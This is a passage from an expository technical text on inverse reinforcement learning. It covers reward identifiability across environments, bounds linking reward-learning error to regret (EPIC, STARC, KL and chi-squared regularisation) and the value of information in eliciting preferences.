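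This gives the robot a policy as good as the person's own. If her driving is worth 7 to her and the best possible driving would be worth 10, the robot also achieves about 7. Its regret is about 3, and watching her for longer won't reduce it. The robot has copied the effects of her bad habits too. A robot that inferred her goals from her behaviour might have done better.

Skalse and Abate (2024) draw a related distinction in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Whether the inferred preferences are really the person's matters a great deal for finding out what she wants, but not much for imitating her, as long as they help with the imitation.

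### When the task changes

Suppose a robot fetches lunch for a person who has always chosen A from A, B and C. The robot brings A, and its regret is zero. One day A is unavailable. Her values might be 10 for A, 6 for B and 2 for C, or 10 for A, 2 for B and 6 for C. Both fit her past choices. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the robot's expected regret is 2, and it would still be 2 if the robot had watched her choose A a thousand more times.

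If she were noisily rational, she would occasionally take B or C by mistake, and she would take her favorite of the two more often than the other. The robot could ignore these mistakes while A was available, but once A is gone, they are its only useful evidence of whether she prefers B or C.

Changing what an action does can cause as much trouble as removing one. Suppose the person values delivery by hand at 4 and has always used a courier who leaves half her parcels at the door and half with a neighbour. Her choices fit valuing the door at 10 and the neighbour at 0, or the reverse, because the courier is worth 5 either way. A new courier leaves nine parcels in ten at the door. He is worth 9 in the first case, so the robot should use him, but only 1 in the second, so the robot should deliver the parcel by hand.

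Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem arises with any evidence that S′-redistribution doesn't change, which includes every kind of demonstration in the table. Whatever average rewards we choose for the actions whose outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, some reward function gives exactly those averages there and fits all the evidence from the old environment. For instance, the new courier would be worth 100 if the person valued the door at 123.75 and the neighbour at −113.75, and the old courier would still be worth 5.

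Rewards like these are implausible, and a designer could rule them out. If she knows that every outcome is worth between 0 and 10, the new courier must be worth between 1 and 9. That is much better than no limit, but the robot still can't tell whether to use him.

A different kind of evidence would settle the choice. Suppose the person also says that she would rather have the parcel at her door than with the neighbour. Her choices already showed that a courier who succeeds half the time is better than delivery by hand, so one who succeeds more often must be better still. This conclusion requires both her choices and her ranking, but even together they don't determine the exact value she places on each outcome. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of evidence always reduces ambiguity when neither already contains all the information in the other. Most of the sources they studied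 have similar ambiguities within one environment, and they suggest that evidence from several environments may help more.

### Learning from surprises

A household robot might face a new task every day. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) models this by splitting the reward into θ, which represents the person's preferences and stays the same across tasks, and a task reward, which the robot knows. In the paper's example, a self-driving car gets a task reward for parking, while θ covers things like courtesy to other drivers. A car that knew only the task reward might park accurately but block other cars in.

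In each task, the robot proposes a policy. If the policy is worse than the best one by more than a tolerance ε, the person is surprised and shows the robot what she would have done. Otherwise, she does nothing. The aim is to limit the number of surprises over any sequence of tasks.

The robot keeps a region, shaped like a stretched sphere, of values θ could still have, and acts as though θ were at the centre. When the robot makes a mistake, her demonstration shows that her policy is better than the robot's. This rules out at least the half of the region where the robot's policy would have been as good. The robot then draws the smallest stretched sphere around what remains and continues from its centre.

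The region gets smaller with every mistake, but it can never get so small that it excludes values very close to the true θ. This limits the number of mistakes. If θ has d unknown components, each between −1 and 1, the proof gives a maximum of

2d(d + 1) · log(4√d / ε)

With ten components and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 1,065 mistakes, whether the robot faces two thousand tasks or two million. In the worst case, any algorithm's mistakes provably grow at least in proportion to d. However, the count ignores any loss smaller than ε, so a robot that stops surprising the person may still cause her small losses every day.

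The robot may never find out what θ is. If every task is the same, one demonstration is enough for it to copy the person from then on, and it learns nothing more. More varied tasks give it more chances to make mistakes and learn from them. Amin and colleagues prove that if no possible task could cause another mistake, the robot's estimate of θ must be within ε of the truth in every component. So a robot that must be ready for any task needs to know the person's preferences almost exactly, and less precise knowledge is enough only when the tasks it might face are limited.

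Knowing θ exactly here means knowing it up to an added constant, since two versions of θ lead to the same best policies in every task if and only if they differ by a constant. Unlike in the earlier results, doubling θ matters, because the task reward sets a fixed scale. Suppose parking is worth 1. The car should park if boxing in a neighbour carries a penalty of 0.6, but drive on if doubling θ raises that penalty to 1.2.

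An earlier paper, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), names these two kinds of gap in the robot's knowledge. Representational unidentifiability covers differences that never affect behaviour, and Amin and Singh consider it superficial. Experimental unidentifiability arises because the robot hasn't watched the person in enough different environments, and watching her in others can remove it.

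If the robot can choose the tasks, it can learn θ very quickly. Amin, Jiang and Singh describe a set of tasks in which the person starts in a random state and can either stay there or leave for a reference state worth 0. The robot adds a known task reward for staying. If she stays, her own reward for that state plus the added amount is at least 0, and if she leaves, it is at most 0. By adjusting the added amount after each demonstration, the robot halves the range of possible values for all states at once. Seven demonstrations are enough to find every component of θ to within 0.01. This is far fewer than the mistake bound, but the robot would have to change the person's environment to set up these tasks, and few people would allow that.

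The paper also considers a compromise in which the environment is fixed and the robot can choose only the task rewards. The robot can identify θ only if the available policies differ enough in the states they visit. If nothing the person does can change how much time she spends in the rain, the robot can't learn from her choices how much she minds it. The robot doesn't need to know this in that environment, because it can't change how much time she spends in the rain either.

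Amin and colleagues note that the original assistance game doesn't remove this kind of ambiguity because it has only one environment. They suggest combining the two approaches. Their robot learns only after it fails, which is reasonable for parking but less so for tasks where a single mistake can do serious harm.

### Watching the person in different conditions

The robot doesn't always need to design experiments, because a person's circumstances change on their own. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) works out how much can be learned by watching someone act on the same preferences under two sets of conditions.

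They begin with a single environment and a person whose choices are random in a known way, with better actions more likely. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 unknown rewards. Her action probabilities in each state have to add up to 1, so her policy supplies only 300 independent numbers. This leaves 100 free, one for each state. Cao and colleagues prove that these are the long-run values v(s) of being in each state. The robot can choose them however it likes, and for each choice exactly one reward function fits her behaviour:

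reward(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · (average of v over the next state)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, and λ sets how random her choices are. Under this formula, one environment is not enough because her behaviour depends on both what she gets now and what she expects later, and the robot can't separate the two.

One day with a different discount factor can be enough to separate the two reward functions, which are indistinguishable on ordinary days. When the woman who stops at the bakery is in a hurry, she might discount later rewards by 0.5 instead of 0.9. If she mostly looks forward to coming home with the bread, stopping is now worth 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8, so she drives straight home, which is worth 10. If she enjoys only the bakery itself, stopping is still worth 11.2, so she stops.

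Cao and colleagues prove that a person's behaviour under two discount factors, or in two environments, determines the reward function up to a constant if the two conditions differ in the right way. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put this requirement in a form that a computer can easily check. Two environments with S states have 2S unknown long-run values in total, and comparing the person's behaviour in the two gives a set of linear equations for these values. The reward function is determined up to a constant exactly when the equations fix all but one of the values. In 100 randomly generated trials with 18 states and 5 actions, the equations always fixed 35 of the 36 values.

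These results assume that the reward for an action in a given state is the same in both environments. That isn't true of the couriers, because sending a parcel is worth 5 with one and 9 with the other. Skalse and Abate point out that letting reward depend on where a step ends reveals ambiguity that the 2021 analysis doesn't capture. A designer can sometimes avoid this problem by attaching the reward to the parcel's final location instead of to the decision to send it.

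Rolland and colleagues also found a common situation in which a person's behaviour never fully determines the reward function, no matter how many environments she is observed in. This happens when the state includes something that changes independently of what she does, such as the weather or a stock price. She may love sunny days, but her choices can't show it because they don't affect the weather.

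A robot can sometimes act as well as possible without fully identifying a person's preferences. Suppose it has watched a person in two environments and has to act in a third. Any reward function that fits the evidence will give a best policy in the third environment if, and only if, watching her there would not have ruled out any more reward functions. This is the strict test from earlier in the section, applied to a new environment, and a computer can check it.

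In one simulation, a robot moved around a windy grid with 400 states, where the wind pushed it one square in a random direction at each step. The robot could never fully determine the reward function, however many demonstrators it learned from. But after it had learned from four, each facing a different distribution of winds, it learned nothing new from a fifth. It could then find the best policy for other wind distributions, although the reward function it had learned was visibly different from the true one.

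A second test used an economic model in which a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity changes at random. The equations had to fix 799 values to determine the reward function, but they fixed only 552. Even so, evidence from two firms with fairly steady productivity was enough to predict the best policy when the random changes were at least 15 times larger. When the researchers told the robot that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, such as sales and the current stock of capital, the robot could determine the reward function exactly.

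In these simulations the robot knew the demonstrators' policies and how each environment worked, so it could solve the equations exactly. A real robot has to estimate both, and if the two environments are nearly alike, a small error in the estimates can cause a large error in the reward function. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure how different two environments are by an angle between the sets of reward changes that can't be detected in each one. The larger the angle, the better the learned reward function works in a third environment. Two environments that barely satisfy the exact condition may therefore be little use in practice.

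This gives the robot a reason to choose the conditions under which it watches demonstrations. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a laboratory that can easily alter the friction or weight of an object but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Their algorithm first requests demonstrations under each available set of conditions in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward function, it requests the next demonstration under the conditions where the best policy depends most on the parts of that function that are still uncertain.

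They measure success by the largest regret across all the available conditions, using values that include a small bonus for randomness. After the initial phase, their bound on this regret shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on the number of available sets of conditions. In experiments, the algorithm learned an equally transferable reward function with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods. The theory assumes that reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator's randomness is known. A version for imperfect demonstrators adds an error proportional to how imperfect they are.

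The guarantee extends to conditions outside the available set, but with an error that more demonstrations can't remove. If some part of the reward function makes no difference to the best policy in any of the laboratory's set-ups, the robot will never learn it there. It can have zero regret in all of them and still do badly in a new setting where that part matters.

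## How errors in learned preferences turn into losses

Most of the results in the previous section assume unlimited evidence. A robot that has watched someone for an afternoon has only an estimate of her reward function. Even if her true preferences are among those it considers, the estimate will be slightly off, so the robot may choose the wrong policy.

### The basic guarantee

If the learned reward is within ε of the true one for every step the robot could take, then any policy's total discounted reward under the learned rewards is within ε/(1 − γ) of its total under the true ones. The first step adds at most ε to the difference, the second at most γε, the third at most γ²ε and so on, which sums to at most ε/(1 − γ).

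The best policy may therefore look worse than it really is by up to ε/(1 − γ), and the policy the robot chooses may look better than it is by the same amount. The robot chooses a policy only if it looks at least as good as every other, so

regret ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives this argument in a more general form. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, returns range from 0 to 100. An error of at most 0.01 at every step then lowers the person's return by at most 2.

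A small error in learned preferences can add up when a choice is repeated. Suppose a robot makes a person either tea or coffee at each of 100 steps, and tea is worth 0.51 to her and coffee 0.49. If the robot has learned 0.50 for both, it values them equally and could choose coffee every time. She would then lose 0.02 at each step, or 2 in total. If the robot made the choice only once, she would lose 0.02 from the same error.

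The guarantee assumes that the robot knows how its environment works. Lobel and Parr also cover a robot that misjudges where its actions lead. If it puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next states, and its rewards are off by 0.01 as before, its estimate of a policy's value can be wrong by about 50 instead of 1. The loss can be twice that, or about 100, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

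### Why the size of the error misleads

In the tea example, the robot that always makes coffee does as badly as possible even though it loses only 2 out of 100, because the best policy is worth 51 and the worst is worth 49. The next table shows three other sets of rewards the robot might have learned.

| Learned value of tea | Learned value of coffee | Largest error | What the robot makes | Loss |
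|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.01 | Tea | 0 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.02 | Coffee | 2 |
| 510 | 490 | 509.49 | Tea | 0 |

In the last row, the robot has multiplied every reward by 1,000. The bound allows a loss of more than 100,000, but the person loses nothing. In the second row, the errors are tiny, but they reverse a choice the robot makes at every step. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point by multiplying a reward function by a very small number and comparing the result with its negative. The two functions assign almost the same rewards but rank all policies in opposite orders.

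A better measure would ignore changes that don't affect behaviour. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed one, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). EPIC first converts each reward function to a standard version that is the same for all functions that differ only by potential shaping. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen distribution of steps, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect correlation and 1 for perfect negative correlation. Correlation ignores scale, so multiplying the rewards by 1,000 doesn't change the distance.

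Gleave and colleagues prove that regret is at most

16K · (size of the true reward function) · (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

Here K is a number large enough that the best policies for the two reward functions never visit a step more than K times as often as it appears in the coverage distribution. With 100 states, 4 actions and a uniform coverage distribution, K might have to be as high as 40,000. If γ is 0.99, the bound on regret is then 64 million times the product of the distance and the size of the reward function. The bound shows that regret approaches zero as the distance does, but it is too loose to give a useful estimate of the loss. Its main advantage is that computing the distance doesn't require knowing how the environment works, so the bound also applies to environments the robot has never seen.

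### What STARC guarantees

The STARC distances (for "standardised reward comparison") do depend on the environment. They remove differences due to S′-redistribution as well as potential shaping. With the original courier, the two ways of valuing the door and the neighbour are therefore at a STARC distance of zero, although their EPIC distance can be above zero. With the new courier, they are no longer equivalent, and their STARC distance is above zero.

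One way to standardise a reward function is to fix any policy, such as acting at random, and work out the long-run value V of each state under it. The reward for taking action a in state s then becomes

average over next states s′ of [R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)]

In the tea example, subtracting the average reward of 0.50 leaves 0.01 for tea and −0.01 for coffee. Dividing by the length of this pair of numbers gives about 0.71 and −0.71. The first and third rows of the table give exactly the same result, so their distance from the truth is 0. The second row gives −0.71 and 0.71, at a distance of 2, the largest possible.

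Skalse and colleagues prove two things about these distances. Suppose the robot switches from one policy to another that is at least as good according to the learned rewards. The true loss from the switch is at most

U · (value of the best policy − value of the worst) · distance

for some constant U that depends on the environment. There is also a smaller constant L for which at least one such switch loses L times the same quantity or more. A small distance therefore rules out large losses, and a large distance means that a large loss is possible. EPIC offers neither guarantee in this form, because the size of a reward function can be enormous even when the best and worst policies are almost equally good. The theorem doesn't say that U is small, however, so a designer would still need to work it out before relying on a particular distance.

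The guarantee covers every switch the robot might make, including a switch between two bad policies, which is more than many robots need. In the earlier example, a person values lunches A, B and C at 10, 6 and 2, and the robot has learned 10, 2 and 6. If the robot chooses lunch every day, the distance between the two reward functions is 1, halfway to the maximum. But the robot brings A, her favorite, so she loses nothing. Skalse and Abate write that a small STARC distance is both necessary and sufficient for low regret, by which they mean the worst regret over all pairs of policies. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong definition and that a weaker one might allow more permissive measures.

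The STARC experiments compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, counting only the regret of optimal policies. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.856 for a STARC distance built from the same kind of norm, and 0.873 for one built from a different norm. In a simulated robot arm, an environment too large for exact calculation, the estimated distance between the true reward function and a shaped version of it was about 0.90, although the real distance is 0. The estimates still ranked the reward functions in the expected order, but they are too inaccurate to support a guarantee.

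Measuring any of these distances also requires the true reward function, which Gleave and colleagues note is rarely available outside benchmarks. A designer usually has only the data the robot learned from.

### Low error on the training data

The basic guarantee requires a small error at every step, but tests of a learned reward function usually report the average error over some set of data, which can be small even when some errors are large. Suppose a kitchen robot learns from 10,000 recorded steps, and in 50 of them the stove is on with nothing on it. Each of these steps is worth 0 to the person, but the robot has learned that it is worth 1. All the other rewards are exactly right, so the average error is 0.005. If the error were at most 0.005 at every step, she could lose at most 1. But the robot now values a policy of leaving the empty stove on all day at 100, when it is actually worth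 0.

Testing on fresh data from the same source doesn't solve this problem, because the new data will contain the same small share of stove steps, while the robot's policy may produce only stove steps.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, work out when a low average error is enough to keep regret low. They call a data distribution safe if every reward function whose average error on it is at most ε leads to regret below a chosen limit. They express error as a fraction of the range of rewards, and regret as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies.

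A low enough average error guarantees low regret when the data include every action in every state with some probability, because a large error anywhere would raise the average. But the average may have to be very low. If there are 1,000 combinations of state and action, all equally common in the data, the average error must be at most 0.00001 to guarantee that no single error exceeds 0.01.

For any fixed average error ε, though, some realistic data distributions allow high regret. This happens when a bad policy stays within a part of the environment that makes up less than ε of the data. A learned reward function can give every step of that policy the highest possible reward and be correct everywhere else. Its average error is then less than ε, but the bad policy is optimal under it. This is hard to prevent in large environments. If 200 bad policies have no steps in common, at least one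 of them accounts for no more than 0.5% of the data, however the designer collects it.

According to their main theorem, a data distribution is safe for a given environment, true reward function and limit on regret if and only if its probabilities satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities. Each inequality concerns one way of getting the rewards wrong that would make a bad policy optimal, and it holds if that mistake would produce an average error above ε. Writing out the list requires the true reward function, so the theorem explains why training error can be misleading but doesn't give designers a test they can run.

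The kitchen robot chose badly because it overvalued something rare, whereas undervaluing it would have been harmless. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) proves that a robot can act nearly as well as possible if its learned rewards are accurate along a single near-optimal policy and are never higher than the true rewards anywhere. The policy the robot chooses appears at least as good as the near-optimal one, whose value it has estimated accurately. Because the learned rewards are never too high, the chosen policy is worth at least as much as it appears to be. The result fails if the learned rewards can be too high. A designer could try to prevent this by lowering the rewards for anything that seldom occurs in the data, but the robot might then avoid things the person would like.

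A reward model's accuracy, which developers of language models often report, has the same kind of weakness as average error. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that, for almost any two levels of accuracy, the more accurate reward model can make true reward rise much more slowly than the less accurate one. This happens if the more accurate model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model produces at the start of training. The result concerns the speed of training, not the final regret.

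### When it helps to stay close to known behaviour

A common precaution is regularisation, in which the designer penalises the robot for departing from a reference policy that behaves acceptably. In training language models, the penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the robot's action probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy. A number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

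For a single choice, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the reference probability of each action by e^(learned reward/λ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the reference policy takes a harmful action once in a thousand times. That action is worth 0 and every other action is worth 1, but the robot has learned a value of 2 for the harmful one. The average error under the reference policy is only 0.002. With λ = 1, the penalty limits the effect of this error, and the robot takes the harmful action 0.27% of the time, but with λ = 0.1 it does so 96% of the time.

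With the stronger penalty, the robot would have taken the rare action only 0.27% of the time even if the action had really been worth 2. Fluri and colleagues prove that regularisation doesn't in general remove the gap between training error and regret, and this example shows why. A penalty weak enough to let the robot improve much on the reference policy may also be weak enough to let it exploit an error.

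The frequency of very large errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the errors are light-tailed, meaning extreme values are vanishingly rare, relaxing the KL penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true value. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are more common, some policies achieve arbitrarily high learned reward while being no better for the person than the reference policy.

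The difference comes from the size of rare errors, as a rough calculation shows. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome to 1% adds only about 0.08 to the KL divergence. If the chance of an error larger than x is e^(−x), one error in a million exceeds about 14, and making errors of that size occur 1% of the time raises the average learned reward by about 0.14. If the chance is 1/x², one error in a million exceeds 1,000, and the average rises by 10 for the same KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors of existing reward models are consistent with light tails, as in the first case, but they warn that future sources of reward may be different.

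Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for another penalty. They point out that in many realistic cases a learned or hand-written reward is very wrong in some states, so a guarantee that assumes a small error everywhere doesn't apply. They assume only that this reward is correlated with the true reward under the reference policy. In ordinary traffic, for example, journeys take less time when average speed is higher, so a designer might reward speed. Once a controller optimises speed, the correlation can break down and journeys can take longer.

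Their penalty is based on the χ² divergence between how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. A KL penalty on actions alone can stay small even when a small change in behaviour leads to a very different state. The χ² divergence also limits how much the average error can grow. The average can change by at most σ times the square root of the divergence, where σ is the error's standard deviation under the reference policy. In the example with the harmful action, raising its probability from 0.1% to 96% gives a KL divergence of about 6.4 but a χ² divergence of about 914.

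Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the robot improves on the reference policy, and the penalty can be weaker when the correlation is stronger. They tested penalties in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and language-model training. Penalising differences in visits led to better true reward in all four, while penalties on action probabilities were hard to tune in some of them. These results measure improvement over the reference policy, so a robot could achieve that improvement and still have considerable regret.

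### Choosing among several possible preferences

The above applies to a robot with one learned reward function. A robot that keeps track of several possible reward functions needs a rule for choosing an action. It can maximise the average value over its belief, which the mean-reward theorem reduces to an ordinary planning problem, or it can choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest.

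Suppose a robot is tidying a desk with loose papers on it. The robot believes there is a 95% chance that the person wants them gone and a 5% chance that she wants to keep them.

| Action | Worth if she wants them gone | Worth if she wants to keep them | Average worth | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw them away | 10 | −40 | 7.5 | 48 |
| File them | 6 | 8 | 6.1 | 4 |

A robot that maximises the average throws the papers away. A robot that guards against the worst case files them.

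The objection to averaging is that it depends on probabilities the robot may have no good basis for. If the chance that she wants to keep the papers is above about 7.7%, filing is better on average too. More evidence often corrects a poor starting belief, but it can't change the relative odds of two reward functions in the same ambiguity set, because they predict exactly the same behaviour. However long the robot watches, those odds stay as the designer set them at the start.

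Worst-case choice avoids this problem by ignoring the probabilities, but that is also the objection to it. Even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the person wanted to keep the papers, the robot would file them. She would almost always lose 4 to avoid a very unlikely loss. The decision also depends heavily on which possibilities the designer leaves in the set, since one extreme possibility can determine it.

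If the robot can act at random, under the worst-case rule it throws the papers away one time in 13, which lowers its largest expected regret from 4 to about 3.7. It is then acting as though the chance that she wants to keep the papers were 1 in 13, the belief under which its lowest achievable average regret is highest. The two rules are therefore less different than they look, because guarding against the worst case amounts to averaging with the least favourable belief.

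### Measuring what the evidence leaves unsettled

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the worst-case rule to measure the cost of ambiguity. Each piece of evidence rules out some reward functions, and the ones that fit everything form the feasible set. The designer also specifies what the robot has to produce, such as a policy for a new environment, and a loss for each possible answer under each reward function. For a policy, the loss is regret. The robot should then choose the answer x that achieves

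smallest over x of [largest over feasible R of loss(R, x)]

The value of this expression is called the uninformativeness of the evidence for the task. The test in the previous section showed only whether a kind of evidence was enough. Uninformativeness measures how far short the evidence falls, in the same units as the loss. The expression uses the worst case because the robot has no probabilities over the feasible set.

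If the task is to choose a policy, the uninformativeness is zero exactly when the robot has decision-sufficient information. In the earlier table with three preferences, the uninformativeness is about 3.33 if the robot can randomise.

Lazzati and Metelli point out that most existing methods don't estimate how much loss might result from optimising an arbitrary reward function in the feasible set. If the task is to report a reward function, the one with the smallest worst-case loss may even lie outside that set. The robot would then report preferences that it knows are not exactly the person's, because they are never too far from any that could be.

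No single algorithm can solve every problem of this kind. The algorithm Rob-ReL estimates how much a person prefers one given policy to another. It accepts near-optimal demonstrations, comparisons of trajectories and comparisons of policies. It finds the smallest and largest differences in value that fit this evidence and reports their midpoint, so its error is at most half the distance between them.

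The data and computation the method needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. This guarantee holds only if at least one reward function satisfies all the evidence by some margin, so the designer can't assume that a demonstration was perfectly optimal. The paper extends the method to some other tasks and kinds of evidence, but not to many others.

In one illustration, a person called Alice values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. One policy always steers right along a road with these items on it, and the other always steers left. Alice prefers the first by 0.39. The algorithm doesn't know her values, but it uses six pieces of feedback to work out that the difference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. It reports the midpoint, 0.20. The actual error is 0.19, but it could have been as large as 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward function consistent with the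 feedback could have led to an error as large as 1.64.

The range includes both positive and negative numbers, so six pieces of feedback weren't enough to establish which policy Alice preferred. Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback in such cases, or accepting a weaker guarantee if no more is available.

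## Learning only what the decision needs

When six pieces of feedback don't settle which policy Alice prefers, the robot can look for a seventh. It could watch her for longer, ask her a question, or try an action and see how she reacts. All of these take time, usually hers, so the robot needs a way to tell which evidence is worth gathering and when to stop. In 1966 Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, showed how to calculate what evidence is worth before it arrives. The value of information is how much the robot's decision is expected to improve if it learns something before it acts.

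### The price of an answer

In the original table, the robot takes c at even odds and the person gets 8. If it could ask which preference she has and get a truthful answer, it would take the matching action, a or b, and she would get 10, so the answer is worth 2. The robot should ask if the interruption takes 1 away from her 10, because she still ends up with 9. If the interruption takes away 3, asking would leave her with 7, so the robot should take c without asking.

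The same calculation works for any question:

value of a question = average, over its possible answers, of the best action's expected value after that answer − the best action's expected value now

A question that reveals θ completely has the value of perfect information, which is the most any question can be worth. This value equals the expected regret of the belief-optimal action, because both are the amount the person loses on average when the robot acts without knowing θ.

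Most questions reveal less. Suppose the person answers in a hurry and names her true preference only 70% of the time. The robot is then 70% sure of the preference she named. Because c remains the best choice until the robot is more than 80% sure, her answer is worth nothing, even though it changed the robot's belief a good deal. If she were right 90% of the time, her answer would be worth 1.

This gives a stopping rule. If the action that is best now would still be best after every possible answer, the question has no value. That action's average value over the answers, weighted by their probabilities, equals its value now, so the two terms in the formula cancel. This is true however much the answer would reveal about θ.

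### Two useless questions can be useful together

The rule holds for a single question considered alone. If the hurried person answers twice, and her mistakes are independent, her answers agree 58% of the time. When they agree, the robot is about 84.5% sure of her preference, and the matching action is worth about 8.45. Together the two answers are therefore worth about 0.26, although neither is worth anything alone.

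The effect can be much larger. Suppose a robot is ordering curtains for someone who has in mind either a blue or a green sofa, and who wants the curtains either to match it or to be the other colour. All four combinations are equally likely. The right curtains are worth 10 to her, the wrong ones nothing, and grey ones 6. If the robot learns only the sofa's colour, or only whether she wants a match, blue and green curtains are still equally likely to be right, so it orders grey. With both answers it can order the right curtains, a gain of 4. If each question reduces the total value to her by 1, the robot should ask both, but it would ask neither if it considered them one at a time.

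A robot can safely stop asking questions when its expected regret is lower than the smallest penalty for asking any remaining question. No series of questions can gain more than the expected regret, and every series carries at least the penalty of one question. If the expected regret is zero, the robot has decision-sufficient information, and no further question can improve this decision. Until it can stop, the robot may have to consider many combinations of questions. Twenty questions, for example, form 1,140 groups of three.

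### From eliciting preferences to decision regions

In 2000, Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr applied the value of information to preference elicitation, which means asking people what they want. Their program starts with a probability distribution over the preferences a person might have, perhaps learned from similar people. It asks the question with the highest value of information, works out the best decision given the answer, and repeats until the expected loss from its recommendation falls below a preset limit. This stopping test is sound because it limits expected regret, but the program looks only one step ahead when it chooses a question. In the curtain example, it would therefore rate a useful question no higher than a useless one.

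In 2002, Craig Boutilier addressed this problem by treating the whole interview as a POMDP. Each question is an action with a penalty, and the program can make its recommendation at any point. An exact solution would evaluate the two questions about the curtains together. Exact solutions are usually infeasible to compute, so Boutilier developed approximations.

In *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014) instead group hypotheses by decision. A decision region is the set of all hypotheses under which a particular decision is good enough. Regions can overlap, because several decisions may be good enough under the same hypothesis. The robot chooses tests to narrow the hypotheses to a single region as quickly as possible, and stops once all that remain lie in that region.

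In the earlier table with three preferences, each pair shared a best action, but no action was best under all three. The regions are therefore {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. If the robot asks whether the person has preference 1, it can stop asking after either answer. If she says yes, a and b are both best, and if she says no, c is best under both remaining preferences. A robot that had to identify her exact preference would need a second question whenever she said no, which is two times out of three.

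Checking pairs isn't enough in that table, so Javdani and colleagues' algorithm, Hyperedge Cutting, tracks groups of hypotheses that don't fit inside any one region. A test cuts a group if its result rules out at least one member. The robot prefers the tests it expects to cut the most groups, giving more weight to probable groups, and it can act once it has cut every group. Finding the best sequence of tests is intractable, but Javdani and colleagues prove that their method is competitive with the best sequence. They tested it on learning from comparisons and on localisation with a robot arm.

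### Why not ask whatever reveals the most?

A common alternative is to ask the question that most reduces the robot's uncertainty about θ. The office-supplies game shows how much the two approaches can differ. Suppose the robot can ask the person directly about θ, and that her own two items don't count. Without asking, its expected regret is 17.8. If it asks whether a paperclip is worth more to her than a staple, it can make 90 of whichever she names, which reduces the expected regret to 0.28.

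Suppose she prefers paperclips, so θ is between 1/2 and 1. Asking whether θ is above 3/4 would halve the range and give the robot one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can carry. But the robot would make 90 paperclips either way, so the question is worth nothing. Asking whether θ is above 5/9 would give only about half a bit, since the answer is probably yes, but it would remove all the remaining regret. If asking this would lose more than 0.28 in value, the robot shouldn't ask it either.

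A robot that tolerates small losses would reach the same conclusion using decision regions. If a decision within 5 of the best is good enough, then the robot can make 90 staples whenever θ is at most 1/2 and 90 paperclips whenever θ is at least 1/2, so it can stop after the first question.

The reason to reduce uncertainty is that the robot may not know what it will have to decide later. Suppose that tomorrow it can make either 90 paperclips or 70 of each. The better choice then changes at θ = 7/9. Learning whether θ is above 3/4, which was useless for today's decision, is worth about 4.4 for tomorrow's, and learning whether θ is above 5/9 is worth nothing. A designer who can't say what the robot will be doing has some reason to learn θ itself, as Amin and colleagues found for a robot that must be ready for any task.

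In the kitchen example from *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the designer knows more. A robot arm carries a knife past a stove, a cat, a mug, a toy brick and a Rubik's cube. The true reward depends on how close the knife comes to the stove and the cat, and on how directly the blade points at the cat. The other three objects don't affect it. A robot could compare paths that differ only in their distance from the mug and learn that the person doesn't care about that distance. Learning this helps only if the robot would otherwise go out of its way to avoid the mug.

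All these calculations need probabilities, but Lazzati and Metelli propose a version for a robot that has none. They define the uninformativeness of the evidence as the smallest worst-case loss the robot can guarantee, and the information gain of a piece of feedback as the amount by which it lowers that loss. Because the robot doesn't know what the feedback will be, it should pick the kind with the largest gain in the worst case. It might be choosing between a demonstration by an optimal person in one environment and a demonstration by a noisier person in another. The gain is never negative, but judging a question by its worst case can undervalue it. If nine of its ten possible answers would settle the decision and the tenth would leave the worst-case loss unchanged, the question scores zero.

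### Acting first and asking later

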